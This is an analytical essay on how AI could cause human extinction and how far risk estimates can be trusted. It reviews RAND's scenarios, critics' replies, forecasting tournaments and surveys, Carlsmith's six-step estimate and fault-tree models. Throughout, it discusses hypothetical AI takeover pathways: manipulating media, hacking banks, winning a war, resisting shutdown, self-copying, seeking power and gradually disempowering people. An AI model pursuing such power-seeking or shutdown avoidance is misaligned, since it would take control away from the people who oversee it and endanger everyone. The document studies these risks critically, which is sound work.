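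The first three requirements are close to Yudkowsky and Soares's premises about conflict, means and correction. The fourth is less prominent in the chess analogy, where Stockfish's electricity never depends on its opponent. The fourth requirement also suggests watching for robots that could run a power station, make computer chips and repair one another without human help, because they would remove a larger obstacle to extinction than a chatbot that writes better code would.

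The objective could come from people instead of the AI system. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that RAND still pictured humans overseeing and carrying out an attack with pathogens. But human attackers would have the same trouble reaching the last survivors, and they would need to outlive most of their victims to do it.

Working through scenarios can suggest defences even when it doesn't yield probabilities. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. These would help whether the attacker was an AI system, a government or a terrorist group.

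### If the AI system takes control first

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied that the RAND team had tested the wrong step. People who seize power by force rarely do it by killing everyone they want to rule. When the Germans bombed Rotterdam in 1940, they killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. On this view, an AI system would need to kill or frighten only enough people to end resistance. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

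If an AI system did gain control, most of the obstacles that RAND found would shrink. It could locate isolated communities before harming anyone, and take its time building robots to replace its human maintainers. It would also have much less need for secrecy. A commenter accused the Observatory of changing the criteria, since RAND had deliberately studied only techniques that could kill everyone. That seems unfair, because RAND asked whether AI could succeed in wiping out humanity, which includes doing so slowly.

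The reply is weaker on how an AI system would take control. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI system would need some equivalent. The Observatory suggests that it might manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or hack banks and pay people to do its work. These are versions of RAND's requirements for persuasion and physical control, so the AI system would still have to meet those requirements, but earlier.

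Controlling a population is also different from killing it. The German occupiers did not set out to kill the whole Dutch population. The argument from instrumental convergence gives an AI system two reasons to kill people: they might switch it off, and they use land and materials it might want. A system that nobody could resist would have only the second reason, so the Observatory needs the conflict premise to hold even after the AI system has won. Another reader reasonably asked for a concrete example. In reply to the comments, the Observatory cited historical genocides as proof that whoever controls a population can easily kill it. Most genocides left survivors, but often because outsiders stopped the killers, and there would be no outsiders to stop an AI system that controlled the whole world.

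The Observatory is right that RAND's calculations do not set an upper limit on extinction risk, because they mostly describe an attack on a world that people still govern. But it has no calculation of its own, and it concedes that "number crunching would do little to either prove or disprove such a scenario".

### Scenarios that are not attacks

A month after the Observatory's reply, Critch and Tsimerman published five detailed stories, including one of the kind the Observatory's critic had wanted. Each story illustrates one category in their taxonomy, which classifies events by who, if anyone, intends to kill. An event that fits several categories goes into the first one it fits, and an intention to kill only some people still counts if nearly everyone dies as a result.

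| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over work, spending and politics, and solar panels replace farms | Most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each border violation with a bigger attack | A global war kills almost everyone |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one of them releases a disease | Most people die within months |
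| Individuals | Small groups rehearse an attack in simulated worlds | Most or all people die |
| An AI system | AI systems win a war with human allies and build an economy that needs no people | They use the remaining humans as raw material |

Everyone clearly dies only in the last ending. In the others, "most" or "almost all" people die, or it is left open whether everyone does, and RAND's arithmetic shows how much that difference can matter. The endings fit Critch and Tsimerman's broad use of "omnicide", but anyone who cites the stories as examples of extinction has to explain what happens to the survivors.

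The fifth story is an example of the order that the Observatory described. The AI systems take control, keep the surviving humans comfortable and entertained, and quietly build robots that can replace them. The survivors don't notice, because they no longer have the power to investigate. The systems kill them only after this. But the story leaves out how the AI systems and their supporters win the war, which is the step a sceptic would most like to see worked out.

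The story in which nobody intends to kill is a bigger challenge to RAND's conclusions. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. In the geoengineering case, The Sociable explains, this is because anyone making so much gas would have to hide it from human observers. But they would have to hide it only if the observers could stop them. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people see farmland disappearing and pollution rising to levels that harm humans but not machines. They protest, but they have lost their economic and political power. The machines don't need to hide anything or want anyone dead. An objective to cause extinction may therefore be necessary, as RAND concludes, only while people are still in charge.

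*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, named the general idea. As Critch and Tsimerman summarise it, the concern is that humanity might slowly lose control of the large systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. Today businesses need people as workers and customers, and politicians need them as voters. In the story, robots take over all of these roles, and nobody with power has much reason to keep humans fed. One of the paper's co-authors, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks humanity could lose all power and go extinct, either quickly through a "rogue AI" or gradually, and that such an outcome "could be more likely than not".

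The story depends on a long series of choices. Governments have to give robots legal rights and let them hold office, and people have to keep accepting this while they still have the votes to refuse. Each choice might look attractive at the time, since in the story AI advisers to politicians improve the economy. That makes a gradual loss of power believable. Extinction is harder to believe, because a machine economy that ignores people would have no reason to search for those in remote fishing villages. To kill everyone, it would have to ruin the whole environment or take over all the land.

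The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between *decisive* and *accumulative* risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms from AI build up and weaken society until a critical event triggers an irreversible collapse. She sees "no inherent reason" to think accumulative risk is less likely than decisive risk, though she says the hypothesis needs more support.

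Accumulative risk doesn't require superintelligence. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of five RAND researchers interviewed for *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), describes AI as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe", like climate change, that erodes trust and institutions. Competition between countries over AI could also make it harder for them to respond together to a pandemic. But Boudreaux is mainly worried about people's quality of life and their ability to govern themselves. His colleague Jonathan Welburn fears that concentrated wealth and power could cause a collapse, which he expects would be temporary but might do harm for generations.

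Neither man is describing extinction. Weak institutions do not kill everyone, but they could leave people unable to contain a disaster that they would otherwise have contained. Accumulative harms therefore matter for extinction risk mainly because they make other pathways more dangerous. An analyst who studies each pathway separately and assumes that governments will respond as well as they do now could underestimate the risk from all of them.

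Humanity could also die out without anyone being killed. Critch and Tsimerman leave out infertility and falling birth rates because they consider killing more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent. Their five categories therefore cover every way of killing everyone, but not every way of going extinct. If each generation were half the size of the one before, 8 billion people would shrink to fewer than 4,000 after 21 generations, or about 600 years. That would leave a lot of time to change course, if people still had the power to do so.

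### What a list of scenarios can prove

A single pathway is enough to refute the claim that extinction by AI is impossible, but only if every step in it holds. RAND's geoengineering case shows that industry could make the Earth uninhabitable, but not that AI could bring this about, because the team could not say what AI would contribute. Critch and Tsimerman give AI a clear role in their stories, but they assert many of the physical and political steps without testing them.

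Failing to find a sound pathway proves less than finding one, and how much it proves depends on how likely the search was to find a pathway if one existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable pathway exists. If a search would find an existing pathway nine times out of ten, an empty result should lower that 50% to about 9%. If it would find one only three times out of ten, the figure should fall to about 41%. RAND's team of three examined three threats already commonly regarded as existential. That was a reasonable place to start, but as the Observatory points out, a superintelligent system would have no reason to limit itself to them. A search by humans is also least likely to find the methods that only a more intelligent system could think of.

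Adding details to a scenario may make it more convincing, but it can only make it less probable. In Critch and Tsimerman's fifth story, a robot carries a bag of cash to an employee of an AI company, who then hands over a copy of the company's most capable system. The scene is easy to picture, but a theft by means of a robot with a bag of cash cannot be more likely than a theft by any means at all. To judge the detailed version more likely is to commit the conjunction fallacy. If there were a 10% chance that one AI system would obtain another's code somehow, and one such theft in a hundred involved a robot with cash, the chance of this scene would be 0.1%.

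By the same arithmetic, a critic gains little by mocking the scene, because ruling out the robot and its cash would lower the 10% only to 9.9%. It is more useful to challenge a step that many scenarios share, such as RAND's requirement that an AI system keep running without human maintainers. Evidence that machines could not maintain themselves for decades would count against almost any plan in which the system outlives humanity, including plans nobody has written down.

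## How far can experts' probabilities be trusted?

RAND's scenarios helped show which pathways are physically possible, but they did not include probabilities. Most of the probabilities in the public debate come from asking people who work on AI. In interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published online in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, estimated the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a figure he finds absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they do not represent the field.

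AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has asked a much wider sample. In December 2024, for its latest survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. The results came out only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises them. The median answer to the main question about the worst outcomes was 10%, twice the previous year's median, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

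The survey question covered both human extinction and a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Someone who puts 1% on extinction and 9% on such a loss of power would answer 10%, and so would someone who puts the full 10% on extinction. The answers are therefore estimates of something close to existential risk, and newspapers that report them as a 10% chance of extinction are overstating what the researchers said.

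Only about one researcher in ten replied, leaving AI Impacts with 1,580 respondents after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Nobody knows whether researchers who give at least 10% were more likely to reply than the rest. If they were twice as likely, their true share would be about 34% rather than the 51% in the sample, and the median would fall below 10%. The sample may also be skewed in the other direction, because staff at the leading companies publish less than they used to and so are probably underrepresented.

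The same respondents gave answers about timing that are hard to reconcile. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but even odds that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. An occupation is made of tasks, so the second date should not be 56 years after the first. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the gap. People who answer a long questionnaire quickly may not have a settled opinion to report, in which case their answers depend partly on how the questions are worded.

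### A tournament for people who disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, helped organise it. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill to produce estimates that both groups could accept.

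Forecasting contests normally pay whoever turns out to be right, but that is impossible for a question about extinction in 2100. For its long-range questions, the institute instead used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other participants will say. The theory is that careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, so the best way to predict other people's careful forecasts is to make a careful forecast yourself. The institute also paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning.

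One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. The middle half of each group's answers looked like this:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The median estimates of the AI experts and the superforecasters differ by a factor of about eight. Estimates vary more than that within each group, and a quarter of the AI experts gave a lower figure than the typical superforecaster, so 3% alone is a poor summary of the experts' answers.

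The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups differed most on the risk from AI and least on the risk from nuclear war. Part of the difference on AI came from expectations about the technology. In a later survey, participants had to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. Many of the doubters pointed to the difficulty of reaching the last few thousand people, which RAND's team later also found very important.

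The estimates may also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange conclusions.

Forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. This doesn't show that better forecasters worry less, because the superforecasters were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom already knew one another's views. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers.

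Question format can affect estimates more than any of this. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people gave percentages and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds. The sample answers printed with the question may have caused some of the difference. Specialists who have already settled on a number should be harder to sway, but the tournament did not test this.

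### Why the two sides stayed apart

Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. In the tournament's peer-reviewed write-up, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where they would never be shown to be wrong. In support, they note that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

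Making ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who believes that AI becomes dangerous only beyond a certain level of ability would do the same. Misjudging how worried other people are is harder to excuse, because those people were available to ask.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" specialists recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement. Asked this time about existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, the sceptics began with a median probability of 0.10% and the concerned group with 25%. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the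 medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

The institute considered four explanations for the disagreement and found moderate evidence against the most obvious one, that the two sides had not listened to each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well.

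It also asked whether the participants expected different things in the next few years. They searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would move one side towards the other. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Most of the disagreement did not depend on anything they expected to observe by 2030.

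The groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, sceptics saw a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI will end badly is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

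The fourth explanation was a difference in general outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted demonstrations.

Both groups were answering the same question, and their final medians still differed by a factor of more than 150, so clearer definitions would help less here than Lohn hoped. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, classifies the disputed premises about AI risk as definitional, factual, causal or moral. The institute's findings mostly concern facts and causes: how fast AI will improve, how often it will acquire dangerous goals, how hard people are to kill and how well society will respond.

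### Three ways to justify a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that such exercises should influence governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask what a forecaster could say to someone who doesn't already agree. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would want to see the evidence, and that an estimate of AI risk deserves the same scrutiny. They think there are only three ways to supply such evidence.

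One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Car insurers look at accidents among similar drivers. They have to decide which drivers are similar, but different choices might change the estimate by only about 20%. Tetlock has defended the method for events that look unique. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a country quitting an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and whether people would lose control of it.

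A forecaster can also calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relation between size and frequency lets them extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable law connects computing power to loss of control. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, even a correct estimate would not address whether people could control such an AI.

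That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which an audience might accept on the strength of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament's written rationales and found speculation much like what anyone might offer. One forecaster imagined an AI system accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the probabilities are too high, because people who think AI could change everything are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

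### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Forecasters who predict elections well may not predict extinction well. Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical argument that we would learn little even from a forecaster's record on rare events. Suppose forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. How long would it take for their scores to show that F is better?

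Under the *logarithmic score*, a forecaster who gave an event the probability *q* receives ln *q* if it happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. Both results are negative, and closer to zero is better. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so F and G differ on only one question in a hundred. Even there G loses little. With a floor of ε = 0.01, G's average loss over all questions is about

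ε² / 4 = 0.000025 per question.

Luck matters far more. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so after *N* questions the random error in a forecaster's average is roughly √(0.1/*N*). That error shrinks to the size of G's loss only when

*N* ≈ 0.1 / 0.000025² = 160 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to detect G's exaggeration. Another common rule, the *Brier score*, takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. It penalizes G even less, so the number rises to about a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates small risks.

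That conclusion is too strong. In their set-up F and G answer different questions, so most of the noise comes from one of them getting luckier events. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A cruder check needs fewer still, because if someone correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

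Exaggerated probabilities can be detected when there are many rare events to forecast. It is harder to find 300 rare events similar enough to extinction by AI that success in forecasting them would be evidence of skill in forecasting extinction. This is the reference class objection again, and the size of the probability adds little to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives a score of minus infinity and can never recover. They say this encourages people who are unsure to report a number from the high end of their range. More exactly, the rule rewards reporting the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really 10%, should report about 1%.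 That is the right figure for deciding what to do, but a listener who hears only "1%" can't tell that the forecaster thinks the risk is most likely ten thousand times smaller.

### What the first results showed

The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had answers by 2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

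The participants also expected too much of green technology. Experts predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions in their own fields, the experts were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if anyone's numbers deserved some trust, it was the superforecasters', because earlier research had found them better than specialists. These results don't support that preference.

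The results on the short-term questions don't support trusting the more worried forecasters either. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between accuracy on those questions and views about long-term risks. With 38 questions, many about things that change slowly, the comparison could have missed a modest relationship. Individual participants also did worse than a simple rule that nothing would change, though that rule could never predict extinction.

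The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that pooling opinions has no clear purpose, because pooling removes errors that differ from person to person. But it can't remove errors that everyone shares, which Narayanan and Kapoor fear most in a community where people read the same essays. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

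### What the numbers are still good for

Forecasters who defend giving such probabilities reply that everybody makes claims about the future, and that numbers show what people mean more clearly than words do. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom), her personal estimate of the probability of disaster, was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use the story to show that people don't know what to make of such figures. But if Khan had just said that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed that her optimism included a roughly one in seven chance of disaster.

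Giving probabilities also commits forecasters to revising them if events go against their expectations. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10%. She is 80% confident that an AI system will cause a national blackout by 2030, and says that a blackout would raise her estimate to 11%. To be consistent, she has to lower it to 6% if there is no blackout, since 0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 6% = 10%. If 2030 passes without a blackout and she still says 10%, other people can ask why. If she had said only that she was "very concerned", she could have kept saying so with or without a blackout.

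Changes in a forecast can also be informative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. But troops were gathering openly, and AI offers fewer signs whose meaning both sides accept. The adversarial collaboration looked for such signs and found weak ones.

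A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a different reply. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that restricting AI would increase it, which Narayanan and Kapoor also claim. They answer in a note that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is an argument about policy (discussed in "Should regulation wait for better evidence?"), and it gives no reason to replace an unreliable estimate of 10% with zero.

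Another reader pointed out that an estimate of AI risk depends on what people are expected to do about it, a problem that better forecasting would not fix. An estimate of the danger from an asteroid can leave out human action, because the asteroid comes whether or not people do anything. But AI exists only because people build it, and its makers work on controlling it as part of making a usable product. A forecaster may say 1% because she thinks the technology is harmless, or because she expects governments to step in just in time. The first reason would justify less concern, while the second would mean that the risk is low only if governments act. Surveys that collect only the number don't show which reason a forecaster had.

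The figures reliably show that many informed people take the possibility seriously and that they disagree enormously about how likely it is. They don't show who is right, and a median makes the disagreement easy to overlook. Evidence theory has two measures, Belief and Plausibility, that distinguish support from ignorance.

### Carlsmith's six steps

A personal probability is easier to understand when the expert shows how they reached it. Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. He considered AI systems that are highly capable, can make plans, and understand how gaining power over people would serve those plans. He then gave a probability for each of six steps happening by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

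| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
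| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. This is the probability of existential catastrophe, so an estimate of extinction would also need the probability that the people who have lost power die. It also leaves out the risk that people deliberately use AI to kill.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities can double a product of this kind. Raising 65% to 75%, 80% to 92% and 40% to 46% wherever they appear is enough. Few people could say why 40% is right and 46% is wrong, so the estimate is accurate to within a factor of two at best, even for someone who accepts every step.

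Yudkowsky has a more general objection to multiplying, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing the path to it into enough stages and giving each a modest-sounding probability. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't refute a 2% forecast, but the reasoning was flawed, because a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, and 50% is too low for the fifth. Carlsmith's probabilities are formally conditional on the earlier steps, as they should be, but they are hard to estimate. To give a figure for the fifth step, he has to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage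 in pursuit of power, and judge, as if he lived in it, whether people would regain control.

Multiplying the probabilities of many required steps can make either extinction or survival look improbable, depending on which is placed at the end of the chain. In a discussion of the adversarial collaboration, one reader noted that the concerned group's summary of its position began with the claim that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". If survival takes six successes with an 80% chance each, its probability is only 26%. A sensible check is to calculate the chances of both disaster and survival this way. If they don't add up to about 100%, some of the steps are wrong, or the chains leave out routes to one of the outcomes.

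Even so, Carlsmith's 5% is more useful than a 10% given without a breakdown, because it lets him and a critic identify where they disagree. A critic who thinks engineers will find it easy to build well-behaved systems can change the 40% in the third row to 5%, which lowers the total to about 0.6%.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every figure of this kind assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Three researchers at Oxford, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows if it might not be. Their main example was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. When a safety report says that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, it gives the chance on the assumption that the report contains no fatal mistake. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument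 is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The first product is the report's own estimate, weighted by the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, weighted by the chance that it is. Suppose the report's estimate is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the risk if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The first product is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

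Assuming only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is generous to an argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many wrong papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong perhaps 1–2% of the times they give a drug, even though a mistake can kill. Ord and colleagues recommend looking for mistakes separately in an argument's theory, model and calculations. Carlsmith's calculation takes a minute to check, so nearly all the doubt about his estimate concerns the theory and the model.

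The formula poses a problem for people who are very sure that AI is safe. In 2022 the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that their reasoning has a serious flaw, the risk in that case has to be below 1 in 100,000 for the total to stay so low. The sceptics argued partly that AI would improve slowly, but within three years it had done several things that superforecasters thought very unlikely. This makes 1 in 10 seem a modest estimate of the chance of a flaw, though it is not evidence that AI will kill anyone by 2030.

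The chance that an argument is flawed is equally a problem for people who are nearly certain of doom. Suppose the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares implied a 95% chance of extinction, had a 30% chance of being flawed, and left a 10% risk if it was. The total risk would be 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 70%. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates as well as raising very low ones. It need not change a middling estimate such as Carlsmith's at all.

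The weak point is the estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, because there is then no argument to base it on. In the example, lowering that risk from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million would reduce the total from one in a million to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that they can't get accurate values and say that rough ones are enough to show when a tiny estimate deserves suspicion. They are right, but this also means that the formula can't produce a probability for AI on its own, and it doesn't require anyone to worry about the alien fleet.

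A second argument reduces this doubt if it doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Sceptics about AI risk argue that progress will be slow, that developers will catch dangerous faults in time, and that remote communities are very hard to reach. These arguments are only partly independent, because an AI system far more capable than anyone expected would be evidence against slow progress, could hide its faults from developers, and would be the most likely to find a way to reach those communities.

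## Which risk methods work without a track record?

Engineers often have to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. They usually divide the accident into smaller failures that have happened many times. A power company may never have seen a reactor core melt, but it has long records of how often pumps, valves and generators break down. If its engineers know how those breakdowns would combine to melt the core, they can calculate the probability of a meltdown.

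According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of this approach was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, whose critics Kaplan and Garrick answered. The study used two kinds of diagram.

A *fault tree* works backwards from the accident. The analyst writes the accident at the top, adds the things that could directly cause it, then the causes of those, and continues down to failures with known rates. The causes meet at gates. At an AND gate every cause has to occur, and at an OR gate one is enough. For two independent causes with probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability is

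AND: p × q

OR: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose a core overheats if the main pump and the backup pump both fail in the same year, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The probability of overheating is then 1 in 10,000. Now suppose both pumps run on the same power supply, which fails in one year out of 1,000. The total rises to about 11 in 10,000, of which 10 come from the power supply. Engineers call the smallest combinations of failures that can cause the accident *minimal cut sets*. Here there are two, the pair of pumps and the power supply alone. Knowing them can be more useful than knowing the total, because engineers can see from them that they should install a second power supply before buying better pumps.

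An *event tree* works forwards from a mishap, such as a burst coolant pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system succeeds or fails. Radioactive material escapes about once in a million years if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then leaks one time in ten.

Both diagrams require analysts to list the possible failures in advance, because any failure they leave out adds nothing to the total. This is reasonable for a machine with known parts and a known job. Jackson and colleagues consider it a poor fit for AI systems, which do open-ended work, reach decisions in ways that people can't inspect, and can fail without any visible sign of error. Even for a reactor, engineers have to judge which failures to include and which of them are independent. Given those judgements, the method can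 estimate the probability of disasters much rarer than any on record. An analyst could put "everyone dies" at the top of a fault tree for AI, but would have no records from which to estimate the probabilities of the failures at the bottom.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree. They considered one family of pathways, in which people build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it is able to dominate the world. Their top event, a major global catastrophe, happens only if six conditions all hold:

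- it is possible for an AI system to become superintelligent by improving itself
- someone builds a seed AI
- containment fails
- people try and fail to make the system's goals safe, or do not try
- the system does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters the system from acting on its unsafe goals

The conditions resemble Yudkowsky and Soares's premises, but Barrett and Baum also divide them into causes. For example, a seed AI might be a copy of a human brain, which would require engineers to scan the brain, convert the scan into digital form and run it as a simulation. It might instead be a new design, for which the tree has four branches. Efforts to make the AI's goals safe might fail because the theory was wrong, programmers misapplied it, or an adversary interfered. Many of the branches end in a box labelled "other", which has the same weakness as Kaplan and Garrick's extra row.

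At some points Barrett and Baum could not decide how the causes combine. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the system improves, openness to correction, and anything else. If one measure is enough, the effort fails only when all four fail, which calls for an AND gate. If all four are necessary, a single failure makes the effort fail, which calls for an OR gate. Nobody knows which is right, so they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?". If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the effort has a 6% chance of failing with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest that analysts could give each version of the gate a probability. Equal weights would give 50%, far from the answer under either version.

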